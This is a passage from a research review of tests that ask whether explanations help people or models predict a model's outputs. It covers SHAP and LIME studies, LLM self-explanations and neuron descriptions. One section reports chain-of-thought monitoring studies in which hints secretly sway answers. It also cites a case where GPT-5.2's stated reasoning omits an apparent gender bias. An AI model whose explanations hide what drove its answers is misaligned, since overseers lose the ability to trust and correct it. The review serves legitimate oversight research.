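1. The researchers write questions with known answers. In forward simulation, a question consists of an input and an explanation of the model's output, and the answer is the output itself. For data bugs, they train many models, some on faulty data and some on sound data. Each question then contains inputs, outputs and explanations from one model, and the answer is whether its data had the bug.
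2. They train an agent on some of the questions and answers. Each combination of explanation and use gets its own agent.
3. They test the agent on new questions. If it does much better with an explanation than without one, the explanation contains information that is useful for that task.

For the data bug, Chen and colleagues used records of adults' incomes. For 10 per cent of the people who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the person's age with the average age, 38. Analysts often fill in missing values this way. A model trained on the altered records may learn that 38-year-olds are unusually well paid.

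Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around one input and reports the weight of each feature. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. An anchor is a rule that picks out inputs for which the model usually gives the same output. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see what each feature contributes.

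### Different winners for different uses

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The agents' scores are from the setting with the most training questions or, for data bugs, the most data per question. A dash means the comparison did not include that explanation.

| Explanation | Forward simulation: agent | Forward simulation: people | Counterfactual: agent | Counterfactual: people | Data bugs: agent | Data bugs: people |
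|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100 | 82 | 100 | 69 | 76 | 48 |
| Anchors | 94 | 76 | – | – | – | – |
| SHAP | – | – | 65 | 41 | 100 | 67 |
| GAM | – | – | 64 | 46 | 100 | 64 |
| None | 89 | 71 | 60 | 49 | 67 | 41 |

People did significantly better at counterfactual reasoning with LIME than with anything else. They did significantly better on data bugs with SHAP or a GAM than with LIME, which was not significantly better than no explanation.

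This difference may come from how the explanations work. Suppose a model's income estimate rises with age until 50 and then falls. Its estimate for a 60-year-old may still be above average, so SHAP gives age a positive score, even though another year would lower the estimate. LIME fits a line to the outputs for people of about 60. The line slopes down, so someone using it would answer the counterfactual question correctly. The data bug could appear as a jump at 38 in a plot of SHAP scores against age, but a line fitted across neighbouring ages would tend to smooth out the jump.

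The bug was also hard to see in individual cases. An agent given SHAP's explanation of a single output detected it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for ten outputs and 100 per cent for 1,000. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people 1,000 explanations at once, as scatter plots. People who take a prediction test one input at a time have little reason to look for patterns across many inputs.

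The reversal is between counterfactual reasoning and finding data bugs. For forward simulation, the human results show only that LIME did better than Anchors, and nobody tested Anchors on data bugs. Results from further agents suggested that SHAP and GAMs would also help with forward simulation. If so, the same explanation could be good for both predicting outputs and finding this bug.

Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people for each explanation in the counterfactual and data bug studies. Different people did each task, so the results compare explanations and don't show whether people who predict a model well are also good at finding its bugs. Participants also practised on 15 examples and learned which of these had the bug, so they knew what kind of bug to look for.

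When the differences between agents were large, the agents' results correctly predicted which explanations would help people. They were a poor guide to people's scores, since people with SHAP scored 67 per cent and the agent scored 100. Chen and colleagues recommend using agents to choose explanations for a human study, not to replace the study.

Stand-ins that already know the subject are less reliable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines language models that simulate the user. On easy tasks, they can closely match the model's answers without seeing any explanations, examples or outputs, because they can work out the correct answer themselves. As with Ben and count_passes, this can be mistaken for understanding the model.

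### How much explanations improve prediction

The human scores for forward simulation come from Hase and Bansal, who tested 32 students with some background in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or not, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same inputs again.

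Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a method that compares the input with a similar known case (a prototype), one that shows which edits would change the output, and a combination of all four. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal divided their results once by dataset and once by type of test, which makes 20 comparisons, so about one could reach significance by chance.

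The 82 per cent for LIME in the table also combines forward and counterfactual tests on the income data. For forward simulation alone, LIME's gain across both datasets was 5.7 points, which was not significant. So the evidence that LIME helps people with forward simulation is weaker than it appears from the table.

### Predicting an AI's advice and rejecting it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared predicting an AI's output with using the AI. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each plate's nutrients. The AI was right about 75 per cent of the time. For half the plates it showed four plates it classed as similar, and for the other half it listed the ingredients it had recognised.

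In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and gave their own.

| Percentage correct | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the AI's answer | 64 | 64 |
| People's own answers when the AI was right | 78 | 81 |
| People's own answers when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |

People predicted the AI's output about equally well with either explanation, but they rejected its mistakes more often when they saw pictures of similar plates (p = 0.01). In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures made the mistake easy to see. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

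They think the difference comes from effort. People who have to predict the AI must study its explanation, even if it is tedious. People who only want the right answer can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. They may be more likely to do this when the explanation is an ingredient list, which participants in the prediction task found more demanding. If so, a prediction test can show what people learn from an explanation when they read it, but not whether they will read it.

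The prediction task may also have been a poor test. People knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would have predicted the AI's answer correctly about 75 per cent of the time. The average score was 64 per cent. If people do worse than this simple strategy, the test might not reveal a real difference between two explanations.

### Heatmaps for three image models

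The best explanation can change even when the task is always prediction. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heatmap, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and used about 240 for each of three models:

- a biased model that told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow
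- a model that had learned to classify leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart
- a generally accurate model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes

Colin and colleagues showed people images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then asked them to predict its answers to new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided these people's accuracy by that of people who had never seen heatmaps, and combined the results over three rounds. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

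Grad-CAM was the best method for the biased model, with a score of 1.34, but did not significantly help with leaves. The Saliency method was among the best for leaves (1.13) but did not significantly help with the biased model (1.06). No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. A highlighted patch of snow is still a strong clue, but a highlighted ear doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have similar ears.

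Colin and colleagues describe the wolf experiment as bias detection, although they didn't ask participants to name the bias. Predicting the model well in this experiment probably comes close to finding its fault. The model misclassified half the images, so participants had to expect mistakes to predict it well, and most people know that snow doesn't determine whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. In the leaf experiment, participants knew too little botany to say whether the model was using a sensible feature or an accidental one, however well they predicted its output.

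The fox experiment is the most discouraging for oversight because the model got half of the fox images wrong, and an overseer of a generally accurate model needs help with the cases the model gets wrong.

### Faults that nobody has pointed out

Participants in the SimEvals study knew what kind of bug to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. A model might, for example, learn to diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

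Adebayo and colleagues planted signals of this kind (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images for one class. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class. They called the model spurious if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the class, and normal if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent.

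Someone who knew about the signal could predict a spurious model's answers to tagged images very well. But a prediction test with no tagged images can't distinguish people who know about the signal from people who don't, just as testing count_passes only on lists that start with a score below 50 can't reveal its bug. The explanations have the same limitation, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

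In the user study, 200 people saw a model that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible spurious signals. They gave people one of three explanations or none:

- SmoothGrad, a heatmap
- TCAV, which measures how much the model relies on a concept that the user chooses
- a list of the training images that most influenced the answer

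People who had no warning gave spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations may have made them slightly more doubtful, but a neutral rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of use. Among people who had a warning, only those who saw TCAV explanations rejected the spurious models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV requires someone to choose the concept to test, so it is most useful to people who already suspect the right one.

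Heatmaps also tended to highlight a tag even in models that ignored it, so an overseer who trusted them might have rejected a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to score explanations when the signal is unknown and argues that some may be effective. But the gap between agents and people in the SimEvals study shows that people may not be able to use all the information in an explanation.

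### Recent studies of prediction and error detection

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) gave 271 people both prediction and debugging tasks. Participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which restaurant a system recommended. The system followed one of three rules, such as choosing the restaurant with the highest total rating. After six practice examples, each person answered six questions: two about which restaurant the system would recommend, two about which change would alter a recommendation, and two about whether a given recommendation was correct.

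| Average percentage correct | No explanation | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | 73 | 81 | 74 |
| Choose a change that alters it | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| Judge whether it is correct | 82 | 91 | 84 |

Text came first in every row, but explanations did not significantly change people's overall scores. These results show no sign of a conflict between predicting a model's outputs and detecting its errors.

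People seem better at detecting errors than at predicting, but guessing was easier too. The error questions had two possible answers and the prediction questions had at least four. If g is the score expected from guessing, the share of questions that people really knew is roughly

(score − g) / (1 − g)

This gives about 71 per cent for error detection and 68 per cent for four-option prediction, so the two tasks were about equally hard.

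The tasks are also unusually similar. The system's own rule served as the specification, and a recommendation was an error if it broke that rule, so a participant could find errors by predicting the recommendation and comparing it with the one given. In every group, one of the five friends had different tastes from the rest, and a rule that adds up ratings could leave that person unhappy every month. A participant could answer all six questions correctly without considering whether this is a flaw in the rule.

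Waterschoot and colleagues did not report whether the people who predicted well also detected errors well. Their data are public, but two questions per task would give an unreliable measure of each person's skill.

The bike rental study by Kruschel and colleagues also compared participants who could question a chatbot about the model with participants who had a fixed set of questions and answers. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about the model's behaviour (50 and 47 per cent) or about its errors (34 and 31 per cent). Here too, neither form of help improved one skill at the expense of the other, but a study of 42 people could easily miss a modest difference.

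*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tests error detection directly by comparing two ways of choosing similar examples to explain a model's answer. With the new method, people rated the model's mistakes as less correct (2.49 against 2.83) and its correct answers about the same (4.33 against 4.35). They got better at noticing mistakes without becoming more suspicious in general. The study would be more useful here if the same people had also predicted the model's answers.

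### The case for simulation tests

Simulation tests are cheap. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one kind of heatmap on one model costs about $50. Buçinca and colleagues, although critical of such tests, accept that realistic experiments can be expensive enough to slow research. In their own study, the real task cost only $3 more per person than prediction ($5 versus $2), but the difference would be much larger if the real task required doctors or engineers.

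The tests are also objective, since a prediction is right if it matches the model's output. The usual, easier alternative is to ask people what they think of an explanation, but their opinions are a poor guide to how useful it is. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they rated more highly. In the food study, most people who used the AI's advice preferred the ingredient lists, even though they missed more of the AI's mistakes with them.

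The strongest claim is that people must be able to predict a model before they can do anything harder with it. *CoAX* (2026) calls an understanding of the AI's predictions a "necessary prerequisite" to working with it effectively and a foundation for auditing. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call prediction a "minimal requirement". They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a model in a simple experiment.

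Their own results partly support this. They showed people graphs with heatmaps and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI's rule was to check one part of the graph for a peak or a dip. Among the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully accurate, 14 could name this rule afterwards, and 12 of those had predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's choices. But of the 23 people who predicted that well, nine named the wrong rule. Some of the nine may have found the pattern hard to put into words, but any who believed the wrong rule would be badly placed to judge whether the AI was using a sensible one.

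Whether an overseer needs to predict a model's output depends on the overseer's job. An auditor may have to predict, before a model is released, how it will behave in a new situation, and an explanation that doesn't improve those predictions is little help. A person checking a model's advice can already see the output and only needs to know whether it is right.

The SimEvals results are evidence against requiring an explanation to help people answer counterfactual questions before it is used to find data bugs. People given SHAP or a GAM did no better on those questions than people with no explanation. A team that chose a debugging tool based on those questions would have picked LIME and discarded SHAP and the GAM, the two explanations that helped people find the bug.

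## Predicting language models from their own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in plain English, which is easier to read than a scatter plot of SHAP scores. Researchers use counterfactual simulation to test whether these explanations help an observer predict the model's answers. The observer sees the model's answer to one question and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question.

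Early tests were discouraging, but by 2026 explanations were removing up to about a third of model observers' mistakes. Most of the test questions are ordinary, however. One study also tested whether observers could detect a hidden influence on a model, and found that better explanations for one task did not carry over to the other.

### An explanation about pork

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Casablanca is in Morocco, where most people are Muslim and pork is uncommon, and that a BLT contains bacon. Someone who reads this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too. When the researchers asked, it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

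The explanation is sensible and factually correct but a bad guide to GPT-4's answers. Chen and colleagues defined two measures of how good a guide an explanation is. Both use only the related questions to which the explanation implies an answer. The BLT explanation implies answers about pork belly and about pepperoni pizza, but not about whether it is easy to find a café.

- precision = the share of these questions on which the answer people infer matches the model's actual answer
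- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

If GPT-4 had given the expected answer about pepperoni pizza and the unexpected one about pork belly, the explanation's precision would be 0.5. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

On yes/no questions that need some general knowledge, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77 per cent and GPT-4's had 81 to 84 per cent. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer. People's explanations of their own answers had a precision of 91.5 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent for GPT-4's on the same questions. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, so Chen and colleagues warned that training models to write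 explanations people like may not improve precision.

These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who always predicted the correct answer would have matched the models about 76 per cent of the time, close to the average precision of 80 per cent.

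### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) added the missing comparison and made it harder to succeed by knowing the right answer. Its yes/no questions have no agreed answer and cover twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. Each question is a short scenario with five phrases that can vary, and the test questions include phrases that don't appear in the examples.

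GPT-4 acted as the observer and estimated how likely each of two small open models was to answer yes to a test question. For each test question, it was given ten similar questions and how likely the model was to answer yes to each, either with or without explanations. The four types of explanation were the model's own written reasoning, a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different answer, and two types of list showing the words that seemed to matter most to the answer.

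Mills and colleagues scored the estimates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with 0 being a perfect match. Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it averaged 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, depending on the type of explanation. No type consistently helped, and the second model's own reasoning made the predictions slightly worse.

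Mills and colleagues tested whether the explanations failed to help because GPT-4 couldn't use them. They replaced the model it was predicting with a simple formula and wrote accurate explanations of the formula. A vague explanation reduced GPT-4's score from 0.54 to 0.30, and one that gave the formula's weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of something simple. Ten people who worked through part of the benchmark also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations of the real model.

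### Eighteen models and five predictors

The largest recent test is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so Mayne and colleagues started from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on similar inputs.

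They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions describe a real case from a public dataset, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may leave their job, and ask for a yes/no prediction. The other question in the pair usually describes another real case that differs in at most two details. One of the seven datasets instead consists of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

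The researchers had five models, four of which were also among the 18, make predictions with and without the explanation. They averaged the predictors' accuracy in each condition and calculated

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The numerator is the ordinary simulatability gain. Dividing it by the predictors' error rate without explanations gives the share of their mistakes that the explanations removed, after subtracting any new mistakes the explanations caused. If accuracy rises from 60 to 72 per cent, the normalised gain is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent also gives 0.30.

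The table shows the models with the lowest and highest normalised gains and three of the larger models.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

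Explanations helped predict every model. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models did not give consistently better ones.

The subject mattered more, with an average normalised gain of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of their answers to the dilemmas made predictions worse, and the normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4 per cent. The weak result on moral dilemmas matters for oversight because overseers often care most about ethical choices.

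Mayne and colleagues also found that, for the ten models they list, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The four men died both times, but the explanation didn't mention gender. An overseer who believed the explanation would have missed this possible bias and predicted the second answer wrongly, so in this case the failed prediction would have been a useful warning.

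The count probably overstates how often explanations mislead, since the predictors may have got some of these cases wrong without the explanation too. Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again, so even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of 78 per cent rather than 100.

### How much of the gain is specific to the model

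An explanation may help predict a model's answers because it contains information about the subject rather than about the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family explained | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
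| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than an explanation from another family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't. But the other family's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so another capable model could have supplied most of what the predictors learned without any access to the model in question.

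*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with reading comprehension questions. Reasoning written by a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped the predictor see that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but any careful reader could have noticed the same fact in the passage.

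Some of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' apparent tendency to overestimate how often a changed detail would change the model's answer. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected different answers in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without explanations and in 12 to 20 per cent with them.

Stronger predictors had less of this habit and gained less from the explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, a normalised gain of 34 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, a normalised gain of 23 per cent. Newer models might gain even less from the same explanations, because they would predict better without them.

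A low gain can even result from making a model more predictable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow the rules it stated. Observers who had not seen the rules then predicted its behaviour more accurately (78.5 per cent, up from 73.0), so the rules could improve their predictions less and the normalised gain stayed low. Because the gain measures how much explanations help, someone choosing an overseer would need to look at each candidate's accuracy instead.

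### Why the results changed after 2023

Some evidence suggests that models learned to explain themselves between 2023 and 2026. Mayne and colleagues tested saved versions of the Olmo 3 models from different stages of training, and the normalised gain generally rose during the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 34.3 per cent by the end of training.

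But the studies also differ in ways that favour the later one. In ALMANACS, the observer without explanations had already seen ten examples of the model's behaviour, while Mayne and colleagues' predictors had seen one answer. Explanations add less when the observer already knows more. ALMANACS also selected scenarios in which it was hard to generalise from the examples, whereas Mayne and colleagues used nearly identical cases and found that the gain from explanations fell when they let the cases differ in more details.

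Model size alone can't explain why the results differ. ALMANACS tested explanations of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Mayne and colleagues found positive gains for newer models with 1 billion or fewer. The subject of the questions may explain more, since ALMANACS includes many ethical questions and the 2026 gains were smallest on moral dilemmas. Nobody seems to have run the ALMANACS test on the 2026 models, which would be the simplest way to tell whether the gains came from better explanations or an easier test.

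### People and models as observers

The 2026 gains come from model observers, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a normalised gain of 5 per cent. With 700 questions in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose with explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the larger automated version of the test, explanations raised the accuracy of one model judge by about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker judge by about 31.

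Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One read that the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. An overseer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may check the model less often.

Model observers have a different weakness in that they can predict a model well by making the same mistakes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* balanced the test as Hase and Bansal did, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would score only 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets, observers that had seen only the task and the possible answers matched the model more than 70 per cent of the time, so they must have matched at least 40 per cent of its wrong answers.

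Some of those "errors" may be answers to questions whose official answers are doubtful. In the other cases, the observer predicted the model's wrong answer because it thought that answer was correct. These predictions count as correct on a prediction test, but an overseer that shares a model's mistakes can't recognise them.

The researchers tried to stop observers from relying on what they already knew by replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1". This created another shortcut, because the best-scoring explanation gave the name each label stood for and nothing about how the model made its decisions.

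### Accurate predictions from a wrong explanation

An explanation can greatly improve an observer's predictions and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose someone says that count_passes, the function that skips the first score, counts every score of 50 or more. In a test of 100 lists, 80 start with a fail, so this explanation gives the right output for those 80. If observers had predicted 50 outputs correctly without it, the normalised gain is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60, which is higher than for any of the 18 models. But the explanation is false, and it hides the bug because it describes what the function should do.

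*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that the common measures of faithfulness check what an explanation mentions and how the output changes when someone edits the input, so they test text and behaviour rather than the model's internal workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because they treat a single run as definitive even though a model's answers can vary. Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this by asking two of their models the same questions repeatedly, and found that inconsistency explained only a minority of the failures.

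Predicting an answer is also different from knowing whether it is right. Mayne and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence and compared that confidence with how much the models' explanations helped.

| Model's stated confidence | Rise in prediction accuracy with explanations | Model's answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58% |
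| Low | 4.5 points | 68% |

Explanations helped most when the model was confident, but confident answers were no more likely to be correct. Observers predicted nearly 80 per cent of the confident answers after reading the explanations. More than 40 per cent of those answers were wrong, but the observers were not asked to identify which. Models rarely stated low confidence, so the last row is less reliable.

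### Detecting a hidden influence

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes simulatability from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use written reasoning to detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as an unwanted influence on its answer. Monitorability is closer to an overseer's job.

In older tests of faithfulness, researchers looked for such an influence by adding a hint to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and checking whether a model that changed its answer mentioned the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say in a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong that this no longer works for the leading models because they have learned to ignore the hints, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is partly why they used ordinary questions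 instead. They acknowledge that it isn't known how explanations in harmless settings relate to those in settings where a model has a reason to mislead, and that an average gain can't rule out rare failures.

Hints still affect some models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that their training hints changed 35 per cent of the answers that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave on a general knowledge test. They also used ordinary related questions, so their study allows a more direct comparison of detection and prediction.

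In the hint test, a monitor reads the question with the hint, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts how the model would answer without the hint. When the hint changed the answer, the monitor has to recognise its influence to predict correctly. A prediction test can therefore reveal an influence if the related question removes it, just as a list that starts with a pass exposes the fault in count_passes. But someone has to suspect the influence before they can write that question.

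Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning from which a monitor could make correct predictions. On one set of logic questions, training with hints raised the share of answers influenced by the hints that the monitor caught from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Training with ordinary related questions raised the monitor's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, that improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning.

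The sizes of these gains aren't directly comparable, because the two tests use different scores and the researchers chose ordinary questions on which the model's answers would surprise the monitor. Hase and Potts also saw no sign that training for one test improved results on the other. This is stronger evidence than the difference in gains, and it means that reasoning that helps a monitor predict ordinary answers may not help it detect a hidden influence.

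Training with one kind of hint did not fully carry over to another kind. Each monitor's score combined the share of influenced answers it caught with the share of other answers it correctly cleared. For one large Qwen model, training with hints in favour of an answer raised this score from 34 to 72 per cent on hints of that kind, but only from 53 to 57 per cent on hints against an answer, such as a note in the question marking one option as incorrect.

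## Predicting a neuron's activity from a description of it

Researchers can also ask an observer to predict the activity of one small part of a model instead of the model's answers. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each word the model reads, and it fires when that number is high. An observer given the description that a neuron responds to years can predict where it will fire in a new text.

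A correct prediction is evidence about when the neuron fires, but not about how it affects the model's answer. Most of the descriptions OpenAI generated in 2023 were poor at predicting when neurons fire, and they were little help in finding neurons that affect the model's answers. Descriptions from late 2026 seem much better.

### How simulation scoring works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a test called simulation scoring at OpenAI. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

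1. The model under study, GPT-2 XL, reads a large amount of text while the researchers record a neuron's activation on each word.
2. GPT-4 sees the passages on which the neuron fired most strongly and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. A simulator, also GPT-4, gets the description and some text, and predicts the activation on each word.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

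Suppose GPT-4 describes an invented neuron as responding to words about money. The simulator predicts its activations on a five-word sentence, using a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Banks | lend | money | to | farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activation (p) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Real activation (a) | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions average 4 and the real activations average 3. The score is

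r = Σ(p − 4)(a − 3) / √(Σ(p − 4)² × Σ(a − 3)²) = 65 / √(70 × 80) = 0.87

The only mistake was predicting that the neuron would fire on "lend". Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations would score about 0.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer, and much lower scores when the model under study was larger.

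Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

### Errors behind a high score

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for words the neuron fired on, and checked whether these fit the description.

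On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the words that fit their descriptions (the precision). Only 50 per cent of the words they fired on fit the descriptions (the recall). One neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The original scores missed such errors because of the texts behind them. GPT-4 made its predictions on ten passages, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half the years it names, but the score can only reveal this if "2001" turns up in the passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

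1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 per cent

So the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

Vague wording also makes descriptions hard to test. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". An observer given the description "mentions of pizza and related food items" can't tell whether it covers pasta, so it is unclear what would count as a wrong prediction.

### Testing whether the model uses the neuron

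Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's answers. Their intervention test copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. For a neuron described as representing years, the researchers give the model "The year after 2000 is", which it completes with 2001, and record the neuron's activation. They then give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron fails the test.

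They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in this way, so they also swapped groups of neurons with similar descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though the descriptions helped somewhat with numbers.

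A description can predict a neuron's activity and still fail this test, because a neuron can carry information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose count_passes, the function that skips the first score, had an extra line, total = len(scores), and never used total again. A reader could predict total for every list, but changing it during a run would never change the output.

Alternatively, the model may use the information but store it in many neurons, so that changing one makes little difference even if its description is right.

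The description may also leave out how the neuron affects later parts of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could make later parts of the model capitalize the next word, or it could be counting sentences. The same description would predict its activity equally well in both cases.

Knowing when neurons fire was still useful in these experiments. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by measuring how closely their activations followed the concept, and swapping these had far more effect than swapping those chosen using GPT-4's descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. This suggests that the descriptions did poorly partly because they were inaccurate.

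### Descriptions that fail on new data

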